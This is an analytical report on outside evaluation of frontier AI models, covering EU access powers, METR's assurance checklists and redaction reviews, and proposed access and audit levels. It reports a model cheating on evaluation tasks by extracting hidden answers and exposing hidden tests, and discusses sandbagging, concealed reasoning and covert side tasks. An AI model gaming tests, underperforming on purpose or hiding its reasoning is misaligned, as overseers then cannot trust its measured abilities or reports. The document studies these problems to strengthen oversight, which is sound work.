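The Commission has limited experience of testing advanced models itself. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. The Commission can now compel access, but Virkkunen says that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time.

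The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of an open letter argue that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it prepared its tests in advance, it could request access to a new model as soon as the model appeared, under its power to investigate systemic risks, without first spending months on documents.

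## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer's cooperation

The European Commission can now compel access to a model, but outside testing of unreleased models still depends mainly on private agreements, which a developer can decline. In September 2026 Anthropic refused to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

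METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI models, has tested models under such agreements. It lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, and developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Typically, the developer lets the evaluator query the model before release, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, and answers questions about it. The evaluator runs its own tests and writes a report, which the developer checks for confidential information. The evaluator can see how the model answers, but it has to take the developer's word for how the company trained the model, what internal tests found, and whether staff can get better results from it than outsiders can.

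### A checklist of assumptions

METR addresses this problem with an "assurance checklist", a list of factual statements that it asks the developer to confirm. It introduced the checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The published evaluation left out some details of the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions in an online comment and wrote that none had affected the conclusions.

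A full checklist appeared that October in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR asked the company whether it could confirm ten assumptions, including these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
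- The developer had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test, even early in training.
- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best the developer had seen.
- The developer knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

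The last item matters most when evidence is withheld. Without it, a developer that stays silent about a bad result can later say that nobody asked. If the developer has confirmed that it is holding nothing essential back, withholding such a result makes that confirmation false. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew they were wrong or incomplete could object.

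METR then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. When it published, it had managed only one, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check. If one relevant employee in five knew about a problem, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would miss it 80% of the time. Ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

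Anthropic found the participants partly through an open call for volunteers, so they were not a random sample either.

A developer can also give a wrong answer without lying. Anthropic told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was important because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer checked each answer.

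METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. A reader knows what METR asked but not which assumptions the company confirmed.

### Reading what the public cannot

For the same review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

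Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. The only redactions material to METR's assessment were details of how the models differed from each other and from an earlier one, including an estimate of how much more computing Anthropic had used to train Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but recommended a public summary, which Anthropic added. However, METR could not directly verify the estimate, so METR, and in turn the public, had to rely on Anthropic for it.

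METR's feedback improved Anthropic's safety case. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems METR raised. Readers of the final safety case see a better argument but cannot tell what Anthropic would have published without that feedback. METR later began publishing its first review alongside the updated one, so outsiders can follow the changes.

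METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assessed the five redactions in the public version of Anthropic's report. METR found the reasons for them broadly accurate, except that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could release some information from another passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

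Some of the other evidence that METR saw was never in the report, so nobody had to redact it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published the answers. Two of them show what readers of Anthropic's report would have missed:

- Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used in training for anything that would reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor.
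- Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR worried less about that result but slightly more about undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

A count of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has left out. The reviewer should also list the private answers that changed its mind, as METR did here.

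METR found another omission by comparing two public documents, much as Mie and Rudén compared pesticide files. Anthropic's report said that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its system card, the technical document published with the model, showed that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them.

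### Stating whether redactions mattered

METR's third method is to state publicly and briefly whether missing material affected its conclusions. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose.

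METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a public summary, opens with a statement that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers can therefore take the visible argument to be roughly the one that persuaded METR. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

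The companies could not veto the public report, but each could leave the project without explanation any time before it approved the release of its information. A reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR could avoid this by publishing the list of participants at the start. Some companies might then refuse to join, but refusing at the start reveals less about the results than withdrawing after the tests.

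A redaction statement is most useful when an evaluator's findings are worrying. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

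Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason, because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR was studying. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

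METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator that has read the withheld evidence can tell readers whether the published account overstates or understates the facts, even if it cannot show them the numbers.

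### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no firm measurement

Evaluators who are given access may still not get an answer. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to its agent software and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. To do this, it gives a model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

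GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The time horizon then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
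|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate hardly limits the answer. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which distinguish a very capable model from a good one.

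None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success may credit the model with skills it lacks. METR published all three figures and did not consider any of them a robust measurement. More documents from OpenAI would not have resolved this, because the problem came from the model's conduct and METR's tasks.

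After its independent measurement failed, METR still concluded that the model was not far more capable than its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared. A safety case should record the failed measurement as an open defeater and not cite the conclusion as if METR had measured it.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and reported incidents from inside the company. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect fairly open cheating, it would probably also detect more worrying behaviour. But a model that misbehaves clumsily in one way might hide something else well. METR itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

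Testing a finished model cannot rule that out. An evaluator would need to examine the developer's monitoring from inside. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each lasted three weeks and uncovered previously unknown weaknesses in the systems the company used to monitor its AI agents.

### What the EU code asks for

A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice must bring in qualified independent evaluators, as well as doing its own tests, when it assesses the most advanced models. It can go without them only if the model qualifies for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. If it found none, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

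This rule sensibly treats a missing outside evaluation as an assurance deficit, but it lets the developer judge first whether anyone was qualified and how much the missing evaluation matters. The AI Office should therefore ask whom the developer approached, when, and why it turned them down.

The code calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that means for a given model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels and match them to the code's own terms for good practice:

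| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions and answers, chain of thought, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each answer | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | More reliably, what the model can do and how its safeguards hold up under attack |
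| AL3, "more innovative" | Also full access to the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | Most accurately, the limits of its abilities and whether the developer's reported results are right |

A calculation shows why AL1 supports only a modest conclusion. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will still miss it about 37% of the time:

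0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At AL2, an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities may be able to estimate the chance of a given short answer directly.

At AL1, the evaluator gets the developer's assertions about its internal tests, and at AL2, it gets a description of the methods. The step from AL2 to AL3 matters most for withheld test results, because the evaluator then gets the full reports. It still needs an index of all the tests to know that no report is missing.

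Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. A drawback of allowing more time is that the developer may change the model during testing.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these levels are one possible reading of the code. They believe developers could offer AL2 now. They found no case of an outside evaluator receiving full AL3 access to a leading company's closed model.

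### How much assurance an audit gives

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives for one model. An evaluator could study a model's internal workings for a month and still have only the company's word about which other models it uses in-house. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit of the company's systems and practices:

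| Level | Basis of the audit | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company supplies | How a particular system performs, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks more broadly |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and procedures | A firmer judgement of the whole company |
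| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice. They recommend it for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no current audit can rule out that a determined developer has hidden a bad result.

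They also want each audit to state when it stops being valid, such as after a major change to the model, so that a developer couldn't cite an old audit in support of a different product. Several of the co-authors, including three from METR, work for organisations that evaluate AI. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers would also gain from a rule that made audits routine.

### The developers' case for limits

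Security is the developers' best argument for limiting evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. One who trains the model further, or probes its filters, learns how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

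The evaluators reply that much of this access can run through the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave them. Developers can add temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries use. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename (METR, 2026).

Such precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These incidents do not justify refusing access that stays on the developer's own servers.

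The demand on staff time is a weaker objection for the largest companies, but still a real one. Staff have to prepare accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release, when they are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every contract from scratch.

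There are also few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of auditors among the conditions for their plan, and warn that this growth could lower quality. If every leading developer wanted 20 days of expert testing before each release, the existing organisations probably could not supply it. A developer can fairly ask for models with large jumps in ability to get priority, but the shortage does not justify giving the available evaluators only a week.

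The fourth complaint is that evaluators' methods are inconsistent, and METR's work supports it. While measuring time horizons, METR found 5 cheating attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 by Opus 4.6. It cautioned that the difference may not be real because it had used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changed the time-horizon estimate more than twentyfold. A developer facing a restriction based on one such number would have good grounds to object.

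Evaluators can remedy this by settling the scoring rule before they begin and publishing the alternatives, as METR did with its three estimates. Developers would help by keeping old models available, so that evaluators could run a new test on both old and new models. Inconsistent methods are also a problem in developers' internal tests, which outsiders are even less able to check.

### Independence without control of access

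METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Its income comes from donations and, in small part, from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It therefore depends on the companies mainly for future access rather than for money.

In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that depending on developers' cooperation affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author might drop such claims, but readers should assume that borderline criticism of a cooperating company is less likely to appear.

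The developer's power over publication has varied from one project to the next:

| Project | Developer's power over the text | METR's account of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication | METR reworded one minor point |
| Four-company report, 2026 | Companies could redact their own information but not veto the report | No unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions |
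| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR changed no conclusions |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact unpublished information | Anthropic removed most of the most useful evidence |

A developer's veto can affect what an evaluator writes even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information, and warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". A developer that cites such an evaluation in a safety case should repeat that warning.

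METR defends the arrangement as a way to find out what good evaluation requires before anyone makes it compulsory. The argument has some force, since companies gave METR more access in 2026 than in earlier years and the four-company report was published without their approval. But companies could withdraw their cooperation, and those most willing to cooperate may have the least to hide.

Brundage and colleagues propose adopting safeguards from other kinds of auditing. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.

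Evaluators could adopt some of this without new laws. Before testing starts, an evaluator and a developer could publish the dates of access, the planned tests and the developer's rights over the report. The evaluator could then list every request the developer refused, in general terms where the details are secret. If the developer ended the project early, the evaluator would be free to say so, and the AI Office could ask why.
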